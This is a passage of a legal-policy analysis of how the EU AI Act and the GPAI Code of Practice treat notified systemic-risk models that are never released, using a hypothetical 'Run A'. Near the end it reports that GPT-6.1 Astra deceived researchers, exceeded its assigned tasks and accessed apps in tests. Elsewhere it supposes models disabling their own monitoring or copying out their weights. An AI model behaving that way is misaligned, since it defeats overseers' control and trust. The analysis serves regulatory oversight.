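The Commission does not appear to have published a count of notifications. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions only that the AI Office has received information since 2025 and has held technical discussions with providers about compliance. According to Mätzler, the Office sent additional questions about Article 55 to providers of systemic-risk models in August 2026. The Office therefore had some idea of which companies provided such models, but it could have drawn on public information as well as notifications.

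Outside estimates cannot supply the missing information. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the threshold dates from mid-2025, so it consists mostly of models whose providers have until August 2027 to notify. Later releases are hard to count because several product names may belong to one model. The public would not learn of a notification about an unreleased model unless the company or the Commission disclosed it.

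Even a published count would include only the models companies had declared. A company that estimates its compute too low, by mistake or on purpose, files no notification. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a similar concern in an open letter from three civil-society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament. The groups argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

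## Arguing that a model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model

A company can argue in its notification that the model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. If the argument succeeds, the company avoids the extra duties in Article 55. A developer with an unreleased model might argue that the model performed worse than expected, or that it can do no large-scale harm because nobody outside the company can use it. The first argument can succeed with good evidence, but the second probably cannot.

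### What a provider may argue and must prove

Under the European Commission's current text of Article 52(2), the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". According to the Commission's FAQ, a provider can argue either that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, or that it presents no systemic risks "for other reasons".

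A provider can try to rebut the compute presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the argument succeeds, the model automatically leaves the systemic-risk class, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities. A provider that relies on "other reasons" can concede that its model is among the most capable, but must then explain why the model poses no large-scale danger. The Guidelines give no example of a sufficient reason.

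The provider bears the burden of proof. In the Guidelines, the European Commission asks for whatever the provider knows at the time about the model's capabilities, including results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). If the model does not exist yet, the provider can forecast its results, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

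- the model's architecture and its number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output, the tools the model is expected to use, and its context length (how much material it can take in at once).

Before the Commission rejects the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, let the provider respond, and give it access to the non-confidential parts of the file. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

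### The effect of the decision

Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. Suppose the company behind Run A notifies on 15 February 2027 and includes arguments against classification. The model passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 March, and the Commission decides on 1 June. The company has the duties of a systemic-risk provider from 15 March, whatever the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the company, and if it rejects them, the duties continue. A company that puts off its risk assessment while it waits therefore risks breaching its duties, unless it can show that they do not apply before release.

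Even after the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the provider must notify it again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, if it becomes known that one will, or if the information behind the decision proves substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Even if nothing changes, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk on the basis of Annex XIII.

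For a model that stays in-house, successfully challenging the systemic-risk classification can require more reporting than an ordinary notification. An ordinary notification also covers later training of the same model, but if the Commission had accepted that Run A's model was too weak to be classified as a systemic-risk model, the company would have to report any further training likely to make it substantially stronger.

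### The model for the procedure: the Digital Markets Act

As of early December 2026, no Commission decision accepting or rejecting arguments under Article 52(3) appears to be public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but not its decisions on contested ones, so the public might never learn that the Commission accepted an argument.

The closest guide is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds thresholds for size and number of users. Article 3(5), whose wording is very close to Article 52(2) of the AI Act, allows the company to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is "exceptionally" not one. The Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word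 does not appear in Article 52, but the Commission uses it in the Guidelines to describe how it will assess arguments about a model's capabilities.

The General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) concerned the owner of TikTok, which had 125 million monthly users in the Union in 2022, above the threshold of 45 million. Bytedance argued that raising doubts about the presumption should be enough to make the Commission investigate further, but the Court disagreed. It held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is called into question, although the company does not have to disprove it conclusively. The evidence does not have to be numerical, as long as it relates directly to the presumption.

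Bytedance appealed to the Court of Justice. In October 2026, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court in a non-binding opinion to dismiss the parts of the appeal that the opinion covered, according to *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026). Biondi restated the standard as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses".

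Some companies have met the standard. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its internet browser outright, and after fuller investigations it left out Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service (Wolters Kluwer, *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*). Opera, a rival browser maker, went to court to have Edge included and lost (Stanciuc 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*).

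The comparison has limits, because the DMA procedure can have two stages. A company first casts enough doubt on the presumption to obtain a market investigation, which then determines whether it is a gatekeeper. The AI Act has no second stage. Under Article 52(3), the provider has to "demonstrate" straight away that the model presents no systemic risks, which seems harder than casting doubt. But if the Commission applies the test in its Guidelines literally, a provider that casts enough doubt will avoid having its model classified as a systemic-risk model.

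A provider could also argue for a lower standard of proof than Bytedance faced. The General Court based the high standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 contains only "exceptionally". But since the Commission borrowed the DMA's language, a provider should prepare evidence that would satisfy the *Bytedance* standard.

### A model that performs worse than expected

The company behind Run A must notify by 15 February, but it will not finish training until about 22 April. Article 52(2) requires it to present its arguments "with its notification", before it knows that the model will fall short of expectations. A company about to start such a large run probably expects a good result.

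If the poor scores arrive in May, no provision clearly lets the company raise them. The right to request a reassessment under Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). The DMA cases are also discouraging. According to Schrepel, Biondi thinks all the evidence must accompany the notification. In *Meta Platforms Inc v European Commission* (2026), which concerned Messenger, the General Court refused to consider a document that Meta had not given the Commission during the original procedure.

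A platform can count its past users when it notifies, but an AI developer has to predict the abilities of a model it has not yet trained. It would be unreasonable to require notification before training and then refuse to consider the results. The Commission has also indicated that it may consider information that a provider supplies later. The safest course for the company is to include its forecast and arguments in the February filing, say that test results will follow, and send them in May.

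The forecast could be based partly on compute. The European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and whether its compute suggests that it is among the most advanced models. Run A used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the threshold and weakens the argument, but this is less than a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimated for Grok-3 in 2025, which supports it. As the leading models grow, Run A's compute becomes weaker evidence that it is one of them.

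#### How far behind is far enough

The Guidelines set no benchmark score below which a model falls outside the class, although experts working with the Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote a framework for categorising models (listed in JRC, 2025). The Guidelines also do not specify how many models count as "the most advanced". Taken literally, "match or exceed" could exclude every model except the joint leaders. The Commission instead asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which suggests a larger group. If that group had 20 members, a model ranked fifteenth would still belong to the class.

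Early notification also makes the argument harder to win, because the Guidelines compare the model with the most advanced models "at the time of notification". Suppose the leading models average 80 points on a broad set of tests in February 2027 and 90 in October, and Run A's model scores 78. The model is 2 points behind the leaders when the company notifies in February, before anyone can use it, and 12 points behind by the planned release in October.

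Another part of the Meta judgment may help the company. The Court annulled the Commission's decision on Facebook Marketplace because the Commission had relied on data from the previous three years and ignored changes Meta made five weeks before the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on the case, explains that the legality of a decision depends on the facts when the Commission adopts it. The changes affected whether Marketplace was the kind of service the DMA covers, not whether Meta had rebutted a presumption, but the principle is general. If the Commission decided on Run A in June, it would struggle to justify ignoring test results from May or stronger models released since February.

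The Guidelines do not provide for a model to lose its systemic-risk classification only because newer models have overtaken it. If the Commission rejects a company's arguments in June, the company could send it new comparisons in October, but Article 52 would not oblige the Commission to make a new decision.

#### What convincing evidence might look like

A model with a low average score can still have a dangerous ability. If Run A's model were poor at mathematics and law but matched the most advanced models at finding flaws in software, its average would be low despite a strength that matters greatly for public security. The Act does not specify whether to compare models overall or ability by ability. Since its definition of systemic risk concerns harm to things such as health and security, the Commission has good reason to look at individual abilities.

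Meta's evidence on Messenger shows that a favourable figure can fail to rebut the presumption. Meta reported that 73% of people in Germany used more than one online messaging service in 2021, but the General Court agreed that this revealed too little about the Union as a whole. Meta also cited Messenger's small share of communication between businesses and consumers, without explaining why its method of calculation was relevant to the presumption. An AI company that submitted one low benchmark score would invite the same objections. It should report results across many fields, test its model and the leading ones under the same conditions, and explain why the tests measure the capabilities at issue.

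The Commission has particular reason to be careful with an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The company chooses the instructions, the tools and the version it tests, and a version fresh from pre-training may do much worse than one that has had further training. A score of 55 against the leaders' 80 would make a strong case against classification if the gaps were similar in every field and the model had its usual tools switched on, but a score of 78 would not, at least if the Commission compared it with the February leaders.

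### A model that nobody outside the company can use

Keeping a model in-house does not change its capabilities, so a company that relies on non-release has to give "other reasons" why the model poses no systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk offers some support, because it refers to a model's reach and to effects that spread across the value chain. A model without users has almost no reach, and no other company builds products on it.

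Under the renotification rule, the Commission could also accept the argument on the basis that the company will not release the model, and the company would have to notify the Commission again if its plans changed.

The words "due to its specific characteristics" are a serious obstacle to arguing that a model should escape classification because it is unreleased. Suppose two companies hold identical copies of a model, and one sells access while the other keeps its copy on its own servers. The copies differ only in what the companies have decided to do with them, and those decisions can change quickly, so it is more natural to treat non-release as a fact about the company than as a characteristic of the model.

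The Commission also rejects any argument that a model poses no systemic risks because of mitigations that the provider has made or plans. The Guidelines do not mention non-release here. If a company withholds a model because it considers the model too dangerous, withholding is clearly a mitigation, and the company has practically conceded the danger. If it withholds the model for commercial reasons, such as keeping an advantage over competitors, withholding is less clearly a mitigation because the company did not act to reduce risk. But the Commission's reason for refusing mitigations still applies, since somebody has to assess and control risks such as theft or harm from the model's internal use. The Guidelines allow a provider to count mitigations towards its duty to reduce systemic risks, so non-release could make that duty easier to meet, but the model would still be classified as a systemic-risk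 model.

Bytedance made a similar argument, objecting that most of its market value came from its business in China and did not reflect its importance in the Union. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court replied that this did not automatically affect Bytedance's ability to use that value to strengthen its position in the Union. Bytedance could have tried to prove that it was unable to do so, but it had not produced the evidence. By analogy, a developer would have to show more than that it has chosen not to release its model, and it is hard to see how it could prove that it was unable to release it.

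Few companies would have good reason to make this argument anyway. On the intent reading, a company that never intends to place its model on the market has no duty to notify. If it files as a precaution, it should first argue that the duty does not apply, and contest the classification only as a fallback. Bytedance took a similar approach in its notification, arguing that it had not met one of the thresholds and that, in any event, it had rebutted the presumptions.

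If a company must notify because its internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market, that use may undermine the company's argument against classification. A model that screens requests to a public chatbot affects people outside the company, even though they cannot operate it. A model that only writes code for staff in Munich affects outsiders less obviously, but its developer would still have to overcome the objections about characteristics and mitigations.

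## Shelving a model after notification, and what the Code then requires

The company behind Run A notified the Commission on 15 February 2027, finished training in April and planned to release the model in October. Suppose that on 1 September, after poor safety test results, it decides not to release the model. The Act has no rule for a model shelved after notification. The Code covers part of this situation, mostly by implication.

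### No procedure for withdrawing a notification

In the European Commission's current text, Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification and does not require a company to report that it has dropped a release. The closest provision, the reassessment in paragraph 5, applies only to designated models and concerns whether they still present systemic risks, not whether a company still plans to sell them.

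The Guidelines also have no rule for a model that its developer has given up. Under them, the European Commission expects a provider to come back to it if the model's compute reaches the threshold after a lower estimate, or if the facts behind a successful challenge to classification change. Both of these expectations concern changes that can bring a model into the systemic-risk class. The Commission's list of documents for EU SEND has no entry for withdrawals either.

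Withdrawing the notification would change little in law, because a model enters the systemic-risk class by meeting a condition in Article 51, not because its provider has filed a notification. If the company withdrew its notification in September, the model would still have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the presumption of high-impact capabilities would still apply. Any argument that the company's duties end when it shelves the model has to rest on the fact that it no longer plans to place the model on the market, and withdrawing the notification would not make that argument stronger.

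The company may therefore stay silent, but it would be wiser to write to the AI Office, which will otherwise expect a Model Report in October and not know why none has arrived. A short letter could give the date of the decision and say whether it is final, what the company will do with the weights, and whether its staff will keep using the model. The company need not worry that the letter will make its notification look false. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the text of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues accept that what signatories tell the AI Office about future business activities is "subject to change".

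### A run stopped before the threshold

Run A adds about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If the company permanently stops it on 10 March, the tenth day, training will have used about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the model will never cross the threshold. The notification was still correct when filed, because the company knew in February that the planned run would cross the threshold.

A model abandoned on day 10 is never classed as a systemic-risk model, so the extra duties never begin, unless it somehow matches the most advanced models after less than a fifth of its planned training. If the company had stopped training on day 20, at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption would already apply to the unfinished model, and stopping would not reverse it.

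The Code gives signatories four weeks from the notification to confirm a Framework. For Run A that deadline is 15 March, five days after the halt. Read literally, the Code would require a company with no other systemic-risk models to finish a Framework for managing risks it no longer has. But Samwald and colleagues define "model" throughout the chapter as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so the company can argue that it no longer has a model the chapter covers. A signatory with other systemic-risk models needs a Framework regardless.

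The company should also be careful with the abandoned weights. If it resumes the run in June, the model will cross the threshold after another 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about four and a half days of training. The February notification arguably still covers the model, since it comes from the same pre-training run, but if the company told the AI Office that the run was over, it should correct that. If it uses the weights to start training another model, the 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP count towards that model's total. If it deletes them and starts from scratch, they probably don't count, because only the lessons its engineers learned carry over.

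### Which Article 55 duties apply before release

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, Article 53 requires technical documentation and a public summary of training content only for models that a provider has placed on the market, so a model that is never placed on the market needs neither. But the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 applies from the start of pre-training. A provider may combine light, continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

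The Commission is less explicit about when the other Article 55 duties begin. On cybersecurity, it repeats recital 115, which says protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate". It gives no starting date for reporting serious incidents, but it counts cyberattacks and theft of a model's parameters as such incidents, and both can happen before release. It gives no separate date for model evaluation either, though a provider can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it.

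For Run A, the lifecycle begins on 1 March, but the model becomes a systemic-risk model only on 15 March. Technically, the company has no Article 55 duties in the first two weeks of training. This gap has little practical value because the company needs its tests and security in place by the fifteenth day.

It is harder to determine whether these duties continue after 1 September. Article 55 applies to providers. On the intent reading, the company was a provider only because it planned a release, and it no longer plans one. The Commission also describes the lifecycle as a model's development, market availability and use, and a model stored unused on a server is in none of these stages. On the other hand, the model would be just as dangerous if stolen on 2 September as on 31 August. A company could also exploit a rule that ended its security duties when it changed its plans, especially if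 it could later change them back.

The text supports the company's argument, at least while the company leaves the model in storage. The argument is much weaker if staff continue to use the model, because use is part of the lifecycle and some internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

The Code gives its signatories more definite instructions, but these do not extend the law. If Article 55 stopped applying to the Run A model in September, a signatory that ignored the Code for that model would break a commitment but not the Act. Few signatories would want to risk this, because the Commission focuses its supervision of them on whether they follow the Code.

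### The Framework and the evaluations during training

Measure 1.1 requires the company to confirm its Framework, meaning that the Framework has received the necessary internal approvals, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. For Run A, the four-week deadline is 15 March 2027, long before the company considers shelving the model. Measure 1.4 requires the company to give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirmation, so by 22 March at the latest. Shelving the model later doesn't undo the confirmation or the AI Office's access.

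The Framework describes a company's methods and contains little about any one model. It explains when the company tests its models, which levels of capability ("tiers") it uses to judge risks, what safeguards each tier requires, and who is responsible. But it could reveal a shelved model, because for each risk with tiers, Samwald and colleagues ask the signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

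Suppose the company's March Framework predicts that one of its models will reach a new tier for cyberattacks in early 2028, but the Run A model reaches it in July 2027. The estimate is then out of date, whether or not the company releases the model. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep this information current and to explain each change in a changelog, and the company must send the update to the AI Office. The explanation could be brief. If the model instead stays within tiers that earlier models have reached, the estimate may not need to change.

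Measure 1.2 requires the company to run "lighter-touch" evaluations of the model, such as automated tests, at points during training that it has defined in advance. It might test the Run A model at every 10^25 FLOP and again before giving more staff access. If the results are worrying, the company must investigate further or carry out a full risk assessment, even if it plans no release.

Otherwise the company has to complete the full assessment only before it puts the model on the market. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so for a launch on 1 October the testers would have to start by about 3 September. A company that shelved its model on 1 September for commercial reasons might never have started them. If it shelved the model because of alarming test results, it would already have some of the evidence, but it would have no duty to finish the assessment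 unless it wanted to develop or use the model further.

### The decision not to proceed

Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to a rule on shelving. A signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. Samwald and colleagues list not making the model available first, followed by further safeguards and another round of assessment.

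Withholding a model because of its risks is therefore one way to comply, but it may not be enough. The measure also covers use, which the glossary expressly says includes use by the signatory itself, so a company that finds the Run A model too dangerous to sell cannot simply let its own engineers use it.

The company may still be able to justify some internal use. The Code treats a model's number of users, its release strategy and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk, so a model that would be unacceptable as a public chatbot might be acceptable in a closed laboratory. The company would have to assess internal use separately, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal the model's full abilities. The argument for internal use is weaker when the risk depends less on customers, such as the risk that the model sabotages research it is helping with.

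A sensible reading of the measure allows training that makes the model safer, but not another month of reinforcement learning to make it more capable. Taken literally, the measure would stop both, because repairing a model is a form of development. That cannot be the intention, since the company has to add safeguards before it reassesses the risks.

No measure requires the company to tell the AI Office that it has decided against release. Measure 7.2 requires a signatory to explain in detail why it chose to proceed, but no measure requires it to explain a decision to stop. This makes sense if the aim is to control what reaches the market. But the reasons for stopping may be more useful to a regulator, because they could reveal dangers that other companies will soon find in their own models.

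### Security until the weights are gone

Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect a model until they make its parameters publicly available for download or securely delete them. This is the clearest duty that continues after shelving, because its end depends on what happens to the parameters, not on the company's plans. If the company archives the Run A model for five years, it must protect the model throughout, unless an exemption applies.

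The minimum standard is demanding. Security must be adequate against insiders and against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. For unreleased parameters, Samwald and colleagues list measures that include:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- alerts if someone copies the parameters to an unmanaged device;
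- encryption in storage and transport, as appropriate;
- a check at least every six months of who and what has access;
- background checks on staff who could read or change the parameters;
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

A signatory may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives. The register is especially important for a shelved model because training leaves many checkpoints, and a team that has moved on to the next project may forget some of them.

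The exemption covers any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding such a model's parameters would achieve little, because a thief could download a better model for free. As downloadable models improve, most shelved models will eventually qualify. For these comparisons, the glossary defines "model" as a single version, so an early checkpoint of the Run A model may qualify while the company still has to protect the final version.

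The meaning of "inferior" is unclear if the shelved model is weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task. Suppose a downloadable model beats the Run A model at mathematics and programming but not at designing pathogens. Comparing average scores would end the Run A model's protection, although stealing it would still give a thief something new. Under the Code, signatories should interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the company should compare the dangerous capabilities individually.

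Deleting the model is the simplest way to end the commitment. The company could then no longer repair it, and safety researchers could not study what went wrong with it.

### Incidents and records

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, and its deadlines apply whether or not the model is released. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

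The most likely incident for a shelved model is a breach. If someone stole the Run A parameters in November 2027, the company would have five days to report it. The same deadline would apply if the model copied its own parameters out of secure storage. A failed attempt to do so in a test would be a "near miss", which requires no report by itself. The AI Office could therefore hear about a theft but not about the tests that led the company to shelve the model.

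A company may report more than it has to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required OpenAI to send. The Commission's template for incident reports makes it easy for a cautious company to send such a report.

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and any systems built on it, ready for the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, which clearly include shelving a model because its risks are unacceptable, but probably not shelving it because it costs too much to run.

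It is unclear how long a company must keep these records for a shelved model. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and for a shelved model that period never starts. This could mean that the company must keep the records up to date indefinitely, because nothing ends the duty, or that it may discard them at any time, because no minimum applies. The second reading would defeat the purpose of having records available on request. A careful company could count the ten years from the day it shelved the model. Signatories must keep documents on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later, so that period applies to shelved models too.

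Commitment 8, on responsibility within the company, also continues to apply, because it concerns the whole organisation. One of its signs of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This is especially valuable for a shelved model, because the Code requires so little reporting.

### Measures that depend on release

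Several of the Code's most informative measures never apply to a model that stays off the market:

| Measure | Requirement | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Yearly review of the Framework | Twelve months after a model goes on the market |
| 3.5 | Post-market monitoring, including access for independent evaluators | Placing the model on the market |
| 7.6 | Six-monthly updates to the Model Report | Being among the company's most capable models on the market |
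| 7.7 | Model Report to the AI Office | Placing the model on the market |
| 10.2 | Published summary of the Model Report, where necessary | A Model Report to summarise |

The yearly review stops being required only if the company has no other systemic-risk model on the market. Even then, the company must review its Framework if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident.

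The most important loss is the Model Report, which would have contained the results of every relevant evaluation, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, estimates of the risks, and the company's reasons for finding them acceptable. The company may hold much of this material on 1 September but does not have to send any of it, although the AI Office can ask for some of it under Measure 10.1.

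Independent evaluators would not necessarily alert the AI Office to dangers in a shelved model. Signatories normally have to involve outside evaluators in the full assessment, but the AI Office receives the evaluators' reports as part of the Model Report or alongside it. If an evaluator found a serious danger in August and the company shelved the model in September, the Code would not require either of them to report the finding to the AI Office.

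### What another model's report may reveal

The AI Office may learn about a shelved model from the Model Report on a different model. The most direct route is Measure 7.1, under which a signatory describes how it developed the model it is releasing, including the training method and data. If the company used the Run A model to write training text for a successor, or to score the successor's answers, an honest description would have to mention this. But the description need only be "high-level", and the required comparison with the company's other models covers only those on the market.

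Under Measure 7.3(4), the AI Office may learn of a model before the company shelves it. A Model Report must outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones. If the company had released an earlier model in June 2027, the report on that model should have given some idea of what was coming in October, so the AI Office would have a forecast of the shelved model but no results from it.

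Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that materially change the risk landscape. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as a new way to improve capabilities, a much more efficient architecture, and reasoning that humans find harder to read. If the company made such a discovery while training the Run A model and used it in a successor, the company should include it in the successor's report. If the company never used the discovery in a released model, the Code has no obvious place for reporting it.

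A company may also have to revise its report on a product already on sale because of what a shelved model does. Under Measure 7.6, the reasons for an update include a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", meaning one with materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. Suppose the Run A model is similar to a chatbot the company already sells, but slightly stronger, and in August it tries to disable its own monitoring. The company would have to consider whether the chatbot might do the same, and update the chatbot's Model Report if the answer undermined the case that the chatbot is safe.

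The company cannot use the shelved model to reduce its work on a successor. The Code allows lighter treatment of a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", but a new reference model must have passed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model shelved without a report does not qualify, even if the company withheld it only for commercial reasons.

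### How the Code took this form, and who has signed it

The drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version in July 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained two commitments for all providers and another 16 for providers of systemic-risk models. It had no key performance indicators, and the drafters wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, but the drafters may have merged some, so the lower number does not by itself show that they removed duties for unreleased models. Because the Code relies on reports rather than fixed indicators, it matters a great deal that the main report depends on release.

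By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the signatories are small companies to which the Safety and Security chapter may never matter, since it concerns only systemic-risk models. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be well placed to settle how the Code applies to shelved models.

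A company that has not signed the Code has to persuade the European Commission that its own means of complying with Article 55 are adequate. In the Guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's measures with those in the Code and explaining any gaps. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and model access throughout the model's lifecycle, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

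The AI Office may know less or more about a non-signatory's shelved model than about a signatory's. The Guidelines don't set a four-week deadline for non-signatories to prepare a document like the Framework. If a non-signatory notified a model in February and shelved it in April, the Office might have only the notification. But if the Office had asked detailed questions in March because it lacked information, it could know more about that model than about a signatory's.

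### Run A from notification to shelving

Assume that the company has signed the Code, accepts the classification of its model, meets each deadline on the last day and has no serious incidents. The AI Office then receives the following:

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Deadline for notification | Estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the method behind it |
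| 1 March | Training starts | Nothing |
| 15 March | The model passes 10^25 FLOP; the company confirms its Framework | Nothing yet |
| 22 March | Deadline for sharing the Framework | The unredacted Framework |
| About 22 April | Training ends | Nothing |
| 1 September | The company shelves the model | Nothing |
| October | Planned release | Nothing; the Model Report would have been due |

On 2 September, the AI Office therefore has two documents. One contains a number that the company calculated before the model existed, and the other describes how the company manages risk in general. Neither shows what the model can do, how it performed in the tests or that the company has shelved it. The Office may know more if the company cooperated informally during training, answered the Office's questions or had to update the Framework because the model had reached a new tier.

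The company has far more information, including the results of the lighter evaluations from March onwards, the safety tests from the summer, a description of the architecture, and a record of why it decided not to release the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in similar circumstances in September 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the model, for safety reasons. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but cancelled the launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

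OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and expected the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which is based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

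These failings are relevant to loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. If OpenAI found that risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 required it to withhold the model and restrict its own use until the risk was acceptable. The decision would belong in the records under Measure 10.1. But a company can set itself a higher standard than the Code does, and the public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI judged the systemic risk unacceptable or just thought the product was not good enough. They also do not describe the kind of harm that would make the failed tests a serious incident.

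OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It does not appear to have disclosed whether both models came from the same large pre-training run. Their similar names don't establish that they did, but the timing is slightly better evidence. Run A's training alone would take 52 days, so OpenAI probably did not begin pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra from scratch after 28 September, although it could have had a second run under way by then.

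The answer matters because of the Commission's one-model rule. There are three main possibilities, assuming that OpenAI offered the released models in the Union:

| GPT-6.1 Astra shares its pre-training run with | Status in the Union |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | A version of a model on the market since September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6 Astra | A version of a model on the market since November 2026 |
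| Neither | A separate model that OpenAI has not released |

In the first case, OpenAI shelved a version rather than a model, so it needed no separate notification for GPT-6.1 Astra. The duties that depend on release already applied to the model as a whole. The shelved version would still be relevant to the Model Report. For risk assessment, Samwald and colleagues define a model as including its most advanced versions, and do not limit these to versions on sale. OpenAI would therefore have to consider whether the failed tests weakened its case that GPT-6 Astra was safe. If GPT-6.2 Astra also came from that run, OpenAI would have had to update the report before releasing that version, and the update would be a natural place to explain what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and how OpenAI had fixed it.

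In the second case, GPT-6.1 Astra was an unreleased model for about two months. On the intent reading, OpenAI had to notify the Commission when it planned the pre-training run, because it meant to release the resulting model. The Model Report was due when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it had to cover that model's development, including the training that produced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

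In the third case, as with Run A, OpenAI would have had to notify the model but would owe no Model Report on it. The AI Office would probably still have had some warning, because OpenAI had to outline its plans for more advanced models in its report on GPT-6 Astra. After the cancellation, the AI Office would depend on OpenAI's records and on whatever OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra. That report should mention GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had used it to train or test its successor, but could omit it altogether if OpenAI had only learned from the failure and started again.

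## What the Commission can find out, do and publish

Suppose the company behind Run A trains the model for its own researchers and sends no notification in February 2027. The Commission would have to learn of the model some other way and find a power that applies to a model not offered to customers.

Most of the Commission's powers apply only to "providers". If a company with an unreleased model also has an older chatbot on the Union market, it is already the provider of that older model, and the Commission can question it as one. A company with nothing on the market there can reply that the Commission has no authority over it.

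### How an unnotified model could come to light

One of the scientific panel's tasks is to look out for such models. The Commission had appointed the panel's 60 independent experts by June 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 90*). Neither ground requires the model to be on the market. A simple majority of the members, 31 of the 60, would have to agree to send an alert (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). An alert can lead to an investigation (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*).

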